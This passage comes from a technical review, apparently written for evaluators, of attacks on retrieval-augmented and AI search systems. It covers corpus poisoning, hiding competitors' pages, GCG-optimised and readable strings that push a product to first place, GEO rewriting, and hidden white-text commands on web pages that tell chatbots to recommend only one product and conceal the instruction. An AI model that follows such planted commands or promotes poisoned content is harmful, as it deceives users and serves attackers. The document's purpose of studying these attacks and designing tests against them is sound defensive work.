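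So an evaluator who measures only retrieval would rate the first two as near-perfect attacks, although they almost never changed the answer. On another collection, HotpotQA, the retriever returned the false passage 99% of the time even with no text added to help it, and the passage changed every answer. Ordinary text on the right subject can both get retrieved and change the answer if it is close enough to the question.

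The 97% figure overstates how well the attack would work in practice. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so in most runs the model read almost nothing else. A web search would normally return one planted page among several genuine ones. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question, and the researchers chose questions with a single factual answer. The language models tested, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

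### Making someone else's page disappear

An attacker can also gain by removing a competitor from the results. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add a few words to another person's page, as a commenter or a Wikipedia editor can. This attacker doesn't know the query, the retriever or the rest of the collection.

The method relies on the fact that any good retriever places texts on the same topic near one another. If a few added words move a page away from other texts on its topic in one model, they may well do so in others. The attacker has a language model write likely questions about the page, then uses a freely available model to find ten tokens that move the page away from the closest of those questions. The algorithm then changes the questions to bring them closer to the page again. Alternating these two steps prevents the tokens from working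 only against the original wording of the questions. The process takes about 23 seconds per page.

Li and colleagues added such tokens to all the correct documents in four collections and tested seven retrievers. For six of them, the share of correct documents in the top 25 fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. For one based on Qwen1.5, the average fell from 35.8% to 28.5%, a loss of about a fifth. The attack is too unreliable for hiding a particular page, but the drop is notable given how little the attacker knows. A better ranker can't recover the pages that the retriever leaves out, because it never receives them.

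The results for the seventh retriever, Qwen3-Embedding, hardly changed. But it is still vulnerable to some attackers, since Ben-Tov and Sharif got their passages into its top ten for every known query when they had the model's weights.

The method does little to promote pages. When Li and colleagues reversed it to push a random document towards unrelated queries, the rate at which the document appeared in the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. They expect it to be no better at promoting a page that is already relevant. A test that looks only for unwanted pages would miss the hiding attack, so it should also check whether pages that used to appear still do.

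### Biases that need no optimisation

Simple edits can also raise a page's score. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) examined monoT5, a ranker that receives a query and a passage followed by the word "Relevant:" and scores the passage by the probability that the next word is "true". The researchers added words from this prompt to passages and measured how far each passage moved in a ranking of 1,000 candidates.

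On the standard version of monoT5, adding "relevant:" five times to the start of a passage raised it by an average of 63.6 places for one set of queries. The effect does not seem to come from the word being read as a claim about the passage, since "relevant: false" raised passages more than "relevant: true", and on the smallest version the neutral word "information:" raised them by 111.7 places. Larger size protected the model only partly. On the largest version, "relevant:" had no such effect, but "important" raised passages by 42.3 places. Rankers that don't use a prompt like monoT5's were also affected, though less.

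The added words did not affect rankings on BM25, since they did not occur in the queries and made the passages longer, which BM25 penalises. A summary sentence written by a language model did raise passages on BM25, because it repeated useful terms. The large average gains can be misleading, because the words helped passages far down the list more than those near the top, and a move from 600th to 540th place doesn't get a page into an answer.

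Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested two simple edits on five embedding retrievers, four rankers and two language models that grade relevance from 0 to 3. One edit inserts the query into an unrelated passage. With BGE-base, a common retriever, one copy of the query at the start got a random passage into the top five 1.6% of the time, and three copies did so 42.9% of the time. When the rest of the passage was random words, three copies got it into the top five 74.6% of the time. Tamber and Lin suggest that random words have no meaning of their own to compete with the query. That would also help explain why optimised nonsense scores so well.

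The other edit adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that already answers the query. When the sentence came at the end, the altered passage reached the top five 54–84% of the time, depending on the retriever. The language models graded the two edits differently. GPT-4o almost never accepted an unrelated passage with the query pasted in, but it gave the top grade to 53.2% of good passages with a random sentence at the start. That share was 93–100% when GPT-4o had also written the good passage.

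The second result may not be an error, since most of the passage does answer the question. But an attacker can still use a helpful page to carry a promotional sentence into the context, and a seller can generate the helpful part with a chatbot. Larger models were not reliably safer. For example, BGE-large was more vulnerable than BGE-base when the sentence came first, at 56.3% against 34.2%.

### Whether the results carry over to web search

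Commercial search engines combine embeddings with keywords, links and site reputation, so a passage that ranks highly on embeddings alone might never appear in a real search. This is a serious objection to most of the experiments above, but the evidence supports some parts of it better than others.

Keyword search offers less protection than the zero result against BM25 suggests. Zhong and colleagues were trying to match many queries with one passage, but an attacker who targets a single query can copy it into the planted page so that the keywords match too. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five pages per query, each with the query followed by an injected command. BM25 returned at least one of these pages in its top ten results for every query in a collection of scientific claims, and for 87.6%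 of queries in a medical collection. A hybrid of keyword search and a simple form of embeddings did no better, at 100% and 91.0%. With only one planted page per query, the hybrid's rates were still 100% and 88.9%.

In an AI search system, the model writes its own queries, so an attacker has to guess at least some of the words. Sung and colleagues tested partial guesses on 162 long queries. Pages containing two words picked at random from the query, about a fifth of its distinctive terms, reached the hybrid retriever's top ten 39.5% of the time, and pages containing four words did so 89.5% of the time. But the test collections held only 5,183 and 3,633 documents. On the open web, thousands of legitimate pages would contain the same four words and compete with the planted page.

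The stages after retrieval can also weaken an attack. Many systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, and use a separate ranker to choose among the chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the query survives in its best chunk. With a chunk size of 128, the median for PoisonedRAG was 32%, and none of the 100 documents kept the 70% typically needed to get past the ranker. A new attack, which makes each chunk persuasive on its own and accounts for the ranker, kept 81%. So chunking stops attackers who don't plan for it, but those who do can adapt if they have access to similar models or to the ranker's scores.

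The size of the loss for PoisonedRAG is hard to reconcile with other results. Its false passages are only about 30 words long, so a 128-token chunk should hold a whole one, unless Nie and colleagues built longer documents from them. The passages planted in the Harry Potter books also often survived OpenWebUI's chunking, even though Ben-Tov and Sharif had not designed them for it. An evaluator should test with the system's real chunk size instead of assuming that chunking will help or hurt the attack.

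Closed collections have no links or reputation signals, so a planted passage enters them on equal terms with every other passage. A new web page, by contrast, has to get into the index and then compete with established sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that even a relevant page isn't guaranteed to be retrieved on the open web. They note that the difficulty of getting a page into search results sustains an industry worth more than $80 billion a year. Their attack avoids this problem by adding text to forum pages that search agents already retrieve.

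In the field test by Liu and colleagues, the choice of site mattered more than the amount of text, which suggests that reputation matters. None of the studies in this section tested an optimised passage against a commercial web index, so their success rates can't be used as estimates for ChatGPT or Google, where the attacker doesn't have the retriever's weights and optimised passages transfer badly between models. The rates are much better evidence about internal systems that search a company's documents with a freely available retriever and no reputation signals.

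### Setting up a retrieval test

For an internal system, the evaluator can copy the collection, add planted passages to the copy, and log which chunks reach the model. The evaluator should test the same message in up to three versions: as plain text, with likely questions in front of it, and, if an attacker could obtain the retriever, with an optimised string. The plain version shows how much of the exposure comes from the subject alone. In the phone experiment the plain version was not retrieved, but on HotpotQA fluent false passages were retrieved without added questions or an optimised string.

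The test questions should be different from those used to write the passages, because a passage written for the exact query is retrieved almost automatically. The number of planted passages should stay below the number that the system retrieves. Otherwise, every passage the model receives may be the attacker's, as with PoisonedRAG.

It also helps to record which documents the planted text displaces. In Sung and colleagues' test on scientific claims, the hybrid retriever returned planted pages for every attacked query, but for 54.7% of the queries it also returned a document that human judges had marked as relevant. The model would have had genuine evidence to compare with the planted text only in those cases.

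For a public web system, the evaluator can't insert pages into the index or see the full list of candidates. Posting a harmless page about an invented subject can show whether the system picks up new text from a given site at all, but it is weak evidence of whether such text would be retrieved on a topic that many pages already cover. For those topics, a more informative first step is to run many versions of the question and record which sites keep appearing and which of those let strangers post.

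## Testing nonsense strings that change what the model recommends

Once the retriever has fetched a seller's page, the seller still needs the model to prefer it to the other pages in the context. The gibberish that Kumar and Lakkaraju added to a coffee machine's entry had this effect. They called it a *strategic text sequence* and assumed that the attacker has the model's weights and knows the whole context. Later researchers mostly kept these assumptions and tried to make the strings less conspicuous.

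### What the string has to achieve

The experiment gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, a context in three parts. The system prompt was an instruction to give a numbered list of recommendations that suited the request. The next ten lines each described an invented coffee machine, with details such as its price, customer rating and intended buyer. The context ended with a question from a shopper who wanted an affordable machine. The main target was the ColdBrew Master, priced at $199. Other machines cost as little as $29, and Llama-2 almost never listed the target.

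The string went at the end of the target's line, after the words "Cold brew lovers". Part of it reads "interact>; expect formatted XVI RETedly_". It contains no claim about the machine and no recognisable command.

To find such a string, an algorithm needs a number to improve. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the probability that the model's answer begins with "1." and the name of the target:

loss(s) = −log Pr("1. ColdBrew Master" | context containing the string s)

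This is the *cross-entropy loss* for that opening, and the attacker wants it as low as possible. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose, hypothetically, that the phrase starts with the tokens "1", "." and "Cold", and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.002. With natural logarithms, these three tokens add 6.23 to the loss. Nearly all of that comes from "Cold", since the model was already very likely to number its list. If the string raises the probability of "Cold" to 0.9, the three-token total falls to 0.13.

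The objective covers only the first few words of the answer, and the model generates the rest. In the answer that Kumar and Lakkaraju print, Llama-2 put the ColdBrew Master first and described it as "relatively inexpensive", although it cost more than three times as much as the machine in second place. A shopper would see a recommendation with a reason. The answer began with a line of pleasantries instead of the exact target opening, so making that opening more likely was apparently enough to put the product first.

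### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient finds it

The algorithm is *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* for *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. They attached a string to a harmful request and optimised the string so that the model would begin its reply with "Sure, here is", because a model that had started to agree usually went on to comply. The shopping attack uses the same method with a different target phrase.

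GCG is a form of the token swapping that researchers use against retrievers. It works like this:

1. Fill the string with placeholder tokens. Kumar and Lakkaraju used asterisks.
2. Run the model on the whole context and calculate the gradient of the loss at every position in the string.
3. For each position, shortlist the tokens that the gradient predicts would lower the loss most. Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256.
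4. Draw a random batch of single swaps from all the shortlists, 512 in their experiments, and calculate the true loss for each.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, far too many to test in every round. The shortlists reduce them to 5,120, and the algorithm tests a tenth of those.

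HotFlip always made the swap that the gradient favoured most. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, calculated the true loss for several swaps, but only at one position chosen beforehand. GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues used both AutoPrompt and GCG to try to make models write exact harmful sentences, testing the same number of swaps per round with each method. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, GCG succeeded for 88% of sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2, the rates were 57% and 3%.

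GCG makes the best swap in its batch even if every swap in the batch raises the loss. The loss can therefore rise for a while, so an evaluator should not give up on a search because its first few rounds look bad.

### Results for two coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju ran GCG for 2,000 iterations on each of two targets. The second was the QuickBrew Express, a more plausible purchase at $89, which Llama-2 usually listed second. They then ran the model 200 times with the string and 200 times without it.

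| | ColdBrew Master, $199 | QuickBrew Express, $89 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place without the string | Not listed | Second |
| Reached first place, with products in a fixed order | Within 100 iterations | Within 1,000 iterations |
| String optimised on one order, tested on shuffled orders | Helped in about 40% of runs, changed nothing in about 60%, rarely hurt | Hurt about as often as it helped |
| String optimised on shuffled orders, tested on shuffled orders | Helped much more often, almost never hurt | Helped more often, seldom hurt |

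The third row matters most for judging the threat, because a real system won't always list the products in the same order. Shuffling the products removed most of the attack's effect on the first machine and all of its average benefit for the second.

This happens because the gradient measures a swap's effect in only one context, where the string follows certain products and precedes others. Some swaps lower the loss only because of that arrangement, and GCG cannot distinguish them from swaps that would lower it in any arrangement. After 2,000 iterations, the string has adapted to one product order out of more than 3.6 million.

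The remedy was to shuffle the products before every iteration. The attacker is then in effect minimising an average over orders:

average loss(s) = mean over product orders of −log Pr("1. [target]" | context in that order, with s)

The algorithm keeps swaps that help in most arrangements. A swap that works in only one may get into the string, but it will do badly in later rounds, and the algorithm will tend to replace it.

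The two machines probably reacted differently to shuffling because they started at different positions. A product that the model doesn't list can't fall any lower, so a string that fails leaves it where it was. The QuickBrew Express started second, so a failed string could move it much lower. An evaluator who tests only products from the bottom of the list will miss this risk and make the attack look safer for the attacker than it is.

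Kumar and Lakkaraju varied the order but not the question, and they used one model. A string that works for a shopper who wants something affordable might fail for one who wants something quiet. The jailbreak results suggest that an attacker could handle varied questions in the same way. Zou and colleagues added up the loss over 25 harmful requests, introducing each new request only after the string worked on the earlier ones. The resulting string succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2.

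### Making the strings readable

Gibberish in a product listing looks wrong to a person, and a perplexity filter can catch it. Two later methods therefore add readability terms to the objective.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

total = 50 × rank + 1 × fluency + 5 × promotional words

The rank term is the same kind of loss as before, based on the probability that the answer starts with "1." and the product's name. The fluency term is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token given the preceding text. The last term penalises a list of words and phrases that would make the manipulation obvious, such as "recommend" and "top choice".

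StealthRank does not swap tokens. It starts from a draft that the model writes when asked for text that would put the product at the top. For each position in the draft, it keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it adjusts all the scores together:

new scores = old scores − step size × gradient of the total + random noise

This procedure is called *Langevin dynamics*. The noise shrinks over the 2,000 rounds and helps the search escape poor solutions. At the end, the method takes the token with the highest score at each position.

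Tang and colleagues tested it on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the coffee machines and similar lists of books and cameras. Target products ranked between 1.5 and 2.5 on average in lists of ten, depending on the model, compared with 3.5 to 5.8 with the original GCG method. The perplexity of the strings fell from thousands or more to between 51 and 110. Results were similar on a second set of products, taken from real shops.

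The comparison somewhat favors StealthRank, because Tang and colleagues let GCG test only 20 swaps per round. Calling the strings "readable" is also an overstatement. One that moved a coffee machine to first place includes the words "a sleek a straightforward-to-use top and the the". When a single token in that string changed, the model stopped mentioning the machine.

They also tested a version that gave more weight to fluency and did not penalise promotional words. It ranked the product about as well as the full method did, at 1.1 against 1.2, but 88% of its successful strings contained words from the list, compared with 6% for the full method. When any fluent text is allowed, the search tends to produce open promotion or a plain request to rank the product first, so an optimised string can become a hidden instruction.

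The other method is Rank Anything First (RAF), from Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*. It writes the string from left to right and finishes one token before starting the next. Each candidate token gets a score with two terms:

total = 40 × rank + w × readability

The readability term is −log of the probability that the model itself would write this token next. Its weight, w, changes from token to token:

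w = 2 × (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the *entropy* of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, and H_max is the highest value H can take. In the middle of a fixed expression, there may be only one natural continuation, so H is low. If it is a tenth of its maximum, w is 1.8, and an odd token is penalized heavily. At the start of a new sentence, many tokens would sound natural, so H is higher. If it is 0.8 of its maximum, w is 0.4, and the smaller penalty leaves a wider choice of tokens.

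RAF selects each token in two stages. The first shortlists 512 candidates from the vocabulary by combining the gradient of the rank term with each token's readability. The second calculates the exact total for each candidate and draws one at random, strongly favoring low totals. RAF repeats both stages until the choice settles, then moves to the next position.

Xing and colleagues tested RAF on the same four models and three product categories that Tang and colleagues used, with the products listed in random order. They also reran the two older methods. The table shows the target's average place across all twelve combinations of model and category. If every product served as the target equally often, the average without any string would be 5.5.

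| Method | Measured by Tang and colleagues | Measured by Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, as in the coffee-machine experiment | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| StealthRank | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| RAF | – | 3.7 |

StealthRank's average rank drops from near the top of the list in Tang and colleagues' tests to about where it would be without any string in Xing and colleagues' tests, even though the products and models are the same and the two teams share a senior member. One likely reason is the choice of which string to score. Tang and colleagues selected the string with the best rank after each round. Xing and colleagues followed one StealthRank run for a book that started in seventh place, reached first after 299 iterations and was ninth after 999. In such a run, scoring the best string would show a success, while scoring the last would show a failure. The test program also matters. When Nimase, Chen and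 colleagues (2026) scored the same StealthRank strings with a different program in *GEO-BENCH*, the gain fell by four fifths.

RAF's tests suggest that the trade-off between strength and readability is less strict than it seems. On Llama-3.1, the full method brought products to an average rank of 3.7. Without the readability term, the average was 5.0, so the strings became less readable and weaker. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without this constraint, the shortlist changes so much between rounds that the search has trouble converging. Without the rank term, the strings were fluent but left products at an average rank of 5.8, which shows that extra text alone does not help.

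RAF can produce quite ordinary English. For an invented book, it generated the false claim that the book "won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction". RAF still uses a gradient to find such text, but a person could have thought of this claim without any access to the model. An optimised string of this kind is hard to distinguish from persuasive rewriting.

RAF tends to fail in two ways. Sometimes the readability term dominates, and the string continues the description smoothly without changing the product's rank. At other times the rank term dominates, and the search keeps finding the same phrases, such as "stainless steel body", for different products. Each listing looks normal on its own, but a marketplace could notice the repetition by comparing listings.

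### Why nonsense can move a model

A model assigns probabilities to the next token after any sequence, including those nobody would write. With 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings, so it would be surprising if none of them made the model favour a given product. This explains why such strings might exist, but not what in them influences the model.

Several experiments show that these strings carry more meaning than they appear to. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of short invented passages, then asked models plain questions about them. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88% of the questions correctly from the garbled text, compared with 98% from the original and 61% from a version with shuffled words and added symbols. The researchers conclude that models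 filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. However, their search started from the words of the original passage and was designed to preserve its meaning, whereas a string that GCG builds from asterisks has no original meaning to preserve.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed 208 ten-token strings that each made a model write a particular sentence. The researchers could delete about a fifth of the tokens without any effect. Other tokens were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Others were fillers, which had to be present but could be almost anything. The last token was nearly always essential, and it usually led into the model's sentence as naturally as in ordinary writing. Some of this may apply to the coffee machine, whose string includes "Cold", the first part of the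 product's name. But in a catalogue, other products and the shopper's question follow the string, so its last token can't lead directly into the answer.

Short, natural phrases are also the easiest to make a model produce. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find nonsense strings that make models write chosen sentences from news headlines, emails, Wikipedia and a set of toxic texts. On Vicuna-7B, this succeeded for 91% of targets with up to ten tokens, but for fewer than 20% of those with more than 22. It almost never worked for targets made of random tokens. A "1." followed by a product name is therefore one of the easiest targets for an attacker. On Llama-2, the successful strings made the target sentence more probable than a plain request to repeat it did.

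Their strings contained clues to the kind of text the model would produce. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki", even though the word never appeared in the sentences. Some jailbreak strings are partly readable too. Zou and colleagues' search found one containing an instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" by it, which is close to what they were optimising for.

Researchers disagree about whether models process such strings differently from ordinary text. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-made prompts concentrate the model's attention on fewer tokens than human-written prompts do, and that a simple classifier can distinguish the two using the model's internal activity. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that GCG strings dominate attention just before a jailbroken model starts its answer. But Rakotonirina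 and colleagues saw similar effects when they deleted or replaced words in normal sentences, and they suspect that the strings exploit the way models process all text. Both could be true, since the mechanism that processes ordinary text may behave differently when the input is unusual.

These studies examined jailbreaks, repeated sentences or questions about a passage, and none analysed the parts of a string that changes a product ranking. It is well established that such strings work on the model used to optimise them, but any explanation of why they change product rankings is still conjecture.

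Nonsense strings are fragile. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of successful strings, and deleting the punctuation broke 97% of those for Llama-2. Several programs process a web page before a model reads it, and any of them might make such a change.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who doesn't have the weights of a commercial model such as ChatGPT has to optimise the string on an open model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the commercial one. Kumar and Lakkaraju point out that jailbreak strings had transferred, but they did not test their own strings on another model.

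Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) reported in *Prompts have evil twins* that unintelligible replacements for ordinary prompts transfer between models. Jailbreak strings that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models got GPT-3.5 to comply with 87% of harmful requests, PaLM-2 with 66%, GPT-4 with 47% and Claude 2 with 2%. A request counted as a success if any of four strings worked. A single string succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 29% with GPT-4. One of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of one of the models under attack.

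*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later tested 13 open models and found that strings transferred inconsistently between models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that strings from a Llama model worked better on a Qwen model than strings from the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. Longer optimisation did not always help either. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, as the strings adapted too closely to the models used to make them.

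Another reason not to apply jailbreak rates to shopping is that the success of a ranking string may depend much more on the details of the model and the list. A ranking string has to favour one named product over nine others, whereas a jailbreak string pushes a model from refusing to complying, and the same push can work for many requests.

The most direct evidence comes from RAF. Xing and colleagues optimised strings for cameras on Llama-3.1, where the products reached an average rank of 3.4. With the same strings, the average was between 3.3 and 3.9 on three other small open models, so the strings transferred among models of similar size. On GPT-5.1, a commercial model from November 2025, the average was 5.76. This is slightly worse than the 5.5 that Xing and colleagues expect with no string, and they report no measurement of GPT-5.1 without the strings, so the result is not evidence that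 the attack worked on that model. They describe it as partial effectiveness, though they do not claim to have reliably compromised such a model.

Even an attacker who has the model's weights may fail if they have to guess the system prompt. Nimase and colleagues found that when the ranking prompt was different, strings from all three methods barely changed the rankings of the model used to produce them.

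### Running the test

For a system built on an open model, the evaluator can run two versions of the attack, one that searches for strings using the operator's real system prompt, which gives the worst case, and one that uses a prompt an outsider might plausibly guess. If only the first succeeds, the system's protection from these particular strings is weak because it depends on the prompt staying secret.

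Both versions should shuffle the products during the search. The evaluator should then test the finished string on product orders, questions and sets of competitors that the search did not use. The evaluator can try several strings and keep the best, as a real attacker would, but should report that string's score from fresh runs. The StealthRank results show how misleading the score from the search can be.

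The test needs the product's rank without any string, measured with the products listed in the same orders. An assumed average such as 5.5 can't replace this measurement, because models prefer some products to begin with. It also helps to test the listing with the same number of random tokens, and with fluent text that wasn't optimised for ranking. If either moves the product just as far, the optimisation added nothing.

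An evaluator should put the string in a real page and run that page through the system's own text extraction, since losing a symbol can stop the string from working. Searches for these strings start from random choices and sometimes get stuck, so an evaluator should run several before concluding that the model resists such strings.

If a system uses a closed model, the evaluator can only test it with strings developed on other models. This takes little effort, but results so far suggest that the strings will usually fail, and a failure doesn't show how the system responds to readable text.

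## Testing readable text and hidden instructions

An attacker who cannot compute an optimised string can still write an argument or a command. Both are easy to write and should survive text extraction better than an optimised string, which is fragile. Most of the well-known experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that have since been replaced, so their success rates are out of date, but their designs are still worth copying with some corrections.

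### What models find convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied what a model does when two pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions that have conflicting answers online, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the 512 tokens of each page that best matched the question. The set they used with Llama-2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

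The model received a question with one passage from each side and had to answer from those passages alone. A passage's *win rate* shows how often it prevailed:

win rate = pairings in which the answer agrees with the passage ÷ all its pairings with opposing passages

The test paired every passage with at least five competing passages, in both orders, because models tend to favour certain positions in the context. Readability and range of vocabulary had no relation to the win rate. The best predictor was the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question, which was strongly related to the win rate in four of the five models, but not in GPT-4.

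Correlations like these could have other causes, so Wan and colleagues also edited the passages. Some edits added things that people tend to find credible, such as scientific references, more information or a neutral tone. Others made the passage more relevant by adding keywords, the question at the top, or one sentence stating the passage's answer. As a control, they added a line thanking the reader. Compared with the control, the credibility edits left the win rate unchanged or slightly reduced it, while the relevance edits raised it substantially.

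The models had little chance to judge credibility, though, because they did not see the page's address, date or headings. The sentence that stated the answer may also have worked by making clear which side a passage supported. For example, one passage that counted as evidence against a link between aspartame and cancer also described a French study that had found a slightly higher cancer risk, so a model could easily misread it.

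Each PoisonedRAG text began with the question so that the retriever would select it, but the question may also have made the model more likely to accept the text by making it look relevant. Including the question may not be enough with newer models, since GPT-4o rejected nearly all of the unrelated passages into which Tamber and Lin had pasted the query.

Asking a model to rate how convincing a passage is can't replace testing how the passage affects its answers. When Wan and colleagues had models rate single passages from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers agreed with.

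### The experiment behind the "40%" claim

Marketers often repeat that generative engine optimization (GEO) makes a page 40% more visible. The number comes from *GEO* (2023) by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, which introduced the term. For each of 1,000 test questions, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and generated new answers using each version.

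Their main measure counts the words in the sentences that cite a page, with exponentially less weight for sentences further down the answer. If a sentence cites two pages, they split its words. They scale the scores for all the sources in one answer to add up to 100, so five equally prominent pages would get 20 each.

| Edit to the page | Visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 |
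| Add statistics | 25.2 |
| Improve the fluency | 24.7 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7 |

The "40%" is the relative increase in an edited page's share of the weighted answer, which rose 7.9 percentage points, from 19.3% to 27.2% (7.9 ÷ 19.3 = 41%). It doesn't measure visitors, sales or recommendations, and the answer could even use the extra words to describe a product's faults.

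The figure also doesn't measure the edit's effect on retrieval, because the model received the same five pages before and after the edit. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most GEO research still uses a fixed set of pages in this way.

The other four pages were also unedited. Since the scores always add up to 100, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once, adding quotations raised the visibility of the page that Google had ranked fifth by 99.7% and lowered the top page's visibility by 22.9%. They present this as good news for small publishers, who rarely rank first. But a shop that already ranks first would do worse if all its competitors took the same advice.

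Adding quotations and references helped here but not in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, where adding keywords helped instead. The experiments used different models and numbers of sources, but I would not expect the two measures to agree even without those differences, because a model can quote a statistic from one page and still give the answer supported by another. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the attacker wants the model to quote a page or to adopt its answer.

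Some of the edits would fail Martinez's test of authentic evidence. In one printed example, about robots and jobs, the rewrite added an unsourced claim that robotic involvement had risen by 70% in a decade, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. A publisher with real figures could make the same kind of edit honestly, but the experiment does not show that the figures have to be real for visibility to rise. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) divides the field into legitimate rewriting and adversarial input such as injected commands, but an invented statistic does not fit neatly into either category.

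Aggarwal and colleagues also tried the edits on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1. Later methods don't rely on a fixed list of edits. AutoGEO, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content* (2025), learns rules that describe a particular engine's preferences and rewrites pages to follow them. It outperformed both the earlier edits and adversarial strategies, so an attacker may not need commands.

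### Hidden instructions on live search engines

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, introduced preference manipulation attacks and tested them on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own domain. Some of the pages carried a command in tiny white text telling the chatbot to mention only that product and not to reveal the command.

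Ordinary searches would not have found these pages, so the test requests included the names of the products and the domain. In one test, Bing had to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

| Camera | Share of answers that recommended it |
|---|---|
| Invented, no command on its page | 34.0% |
| Invented, with a hidden command | 59.4% |
| Real brands | 57.9% |

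The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can recommend several cameras. The command made up for the invented camera's lack of a known name, but it did not get the camera recommended much more often than the established brands.

A second test used two similar invented cameras. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both. With a hidden command on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already recommended that camera every time, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the other one less often. An evaluator who tracked only the promoted camera would have seen no benefit.

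The command also worked better when it echoed the user's request. The attacker's camera was then the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% otherwise. This fits what Wan and colleagues found about relevance.

A command on one site can also promote another site. Nestaas and colleagues placed one on the page of an invented news provider, telling the model to report only another provider's stories. Bing followed the command in at most 25% of runs, and Perplexity did so more often. In 80% of the successful attacks on Bing, the answer did not mention the page containing the command, so a user who checked every link would find nothing wrong. Other planted texts made Bing leave out a provider or dismiss a single story as a hoax.

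On Bing, this attack worked best when the page with the command was the last one the model read, so a page may not need to rank well to do damage. In half of the sampled searches on popular topics, Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth in Bing's index.

Nestaas and colleagues also tested *plugins*, external tools that a model chooses by reading their descriptions. Manipulating a plugin's description made the model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose it as to choose a comparable one. Ordinary boasting was not enough, but accusing competing plugins of serious scandals worked. The researchers count this as manipulation without an explicit command, although their printed example ends with an instruction to use a particular plugin.

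The main weakness of the search experiments is that the requests named the test domain. To address this, the researchers took their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well, and added a command to call it the only reliable source. They then asked about the laboratory in general terms. Perplexity's default model and GPT-4o repeated the claim in all eight runs in which they read the page, and Claude 3 Opus did so in all seven. Claude still cited the laboratory's official site in five of those runs, but in four of them only to warn that the site could not be trusted. The attack therefore worked in an ordinary search, though on a subject with few competing pages.

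Microsoft responded that it was building more protection. Khodayari and colleagues later collected cruder commands from the web, and commercial models rarely followed them.

### When every seller attacks

If one seller gains from a hidden command, its competitors have a reason to add their own. Nestaas and colleagues describe the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if nobody had attacked. The table illustrates this with invented recommendation rates for two sellers.

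| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | A 80%, B 80% | A 30%, B 95% |
| A attacks | A 95%, B 30% | A 50%, B 50% |

Attacking can raise A from 80% to 95% if B stays honest, and from 30% to 50% if B attacks. A therefore attacks either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up at 50%, when they could have had 80% by staying honest.

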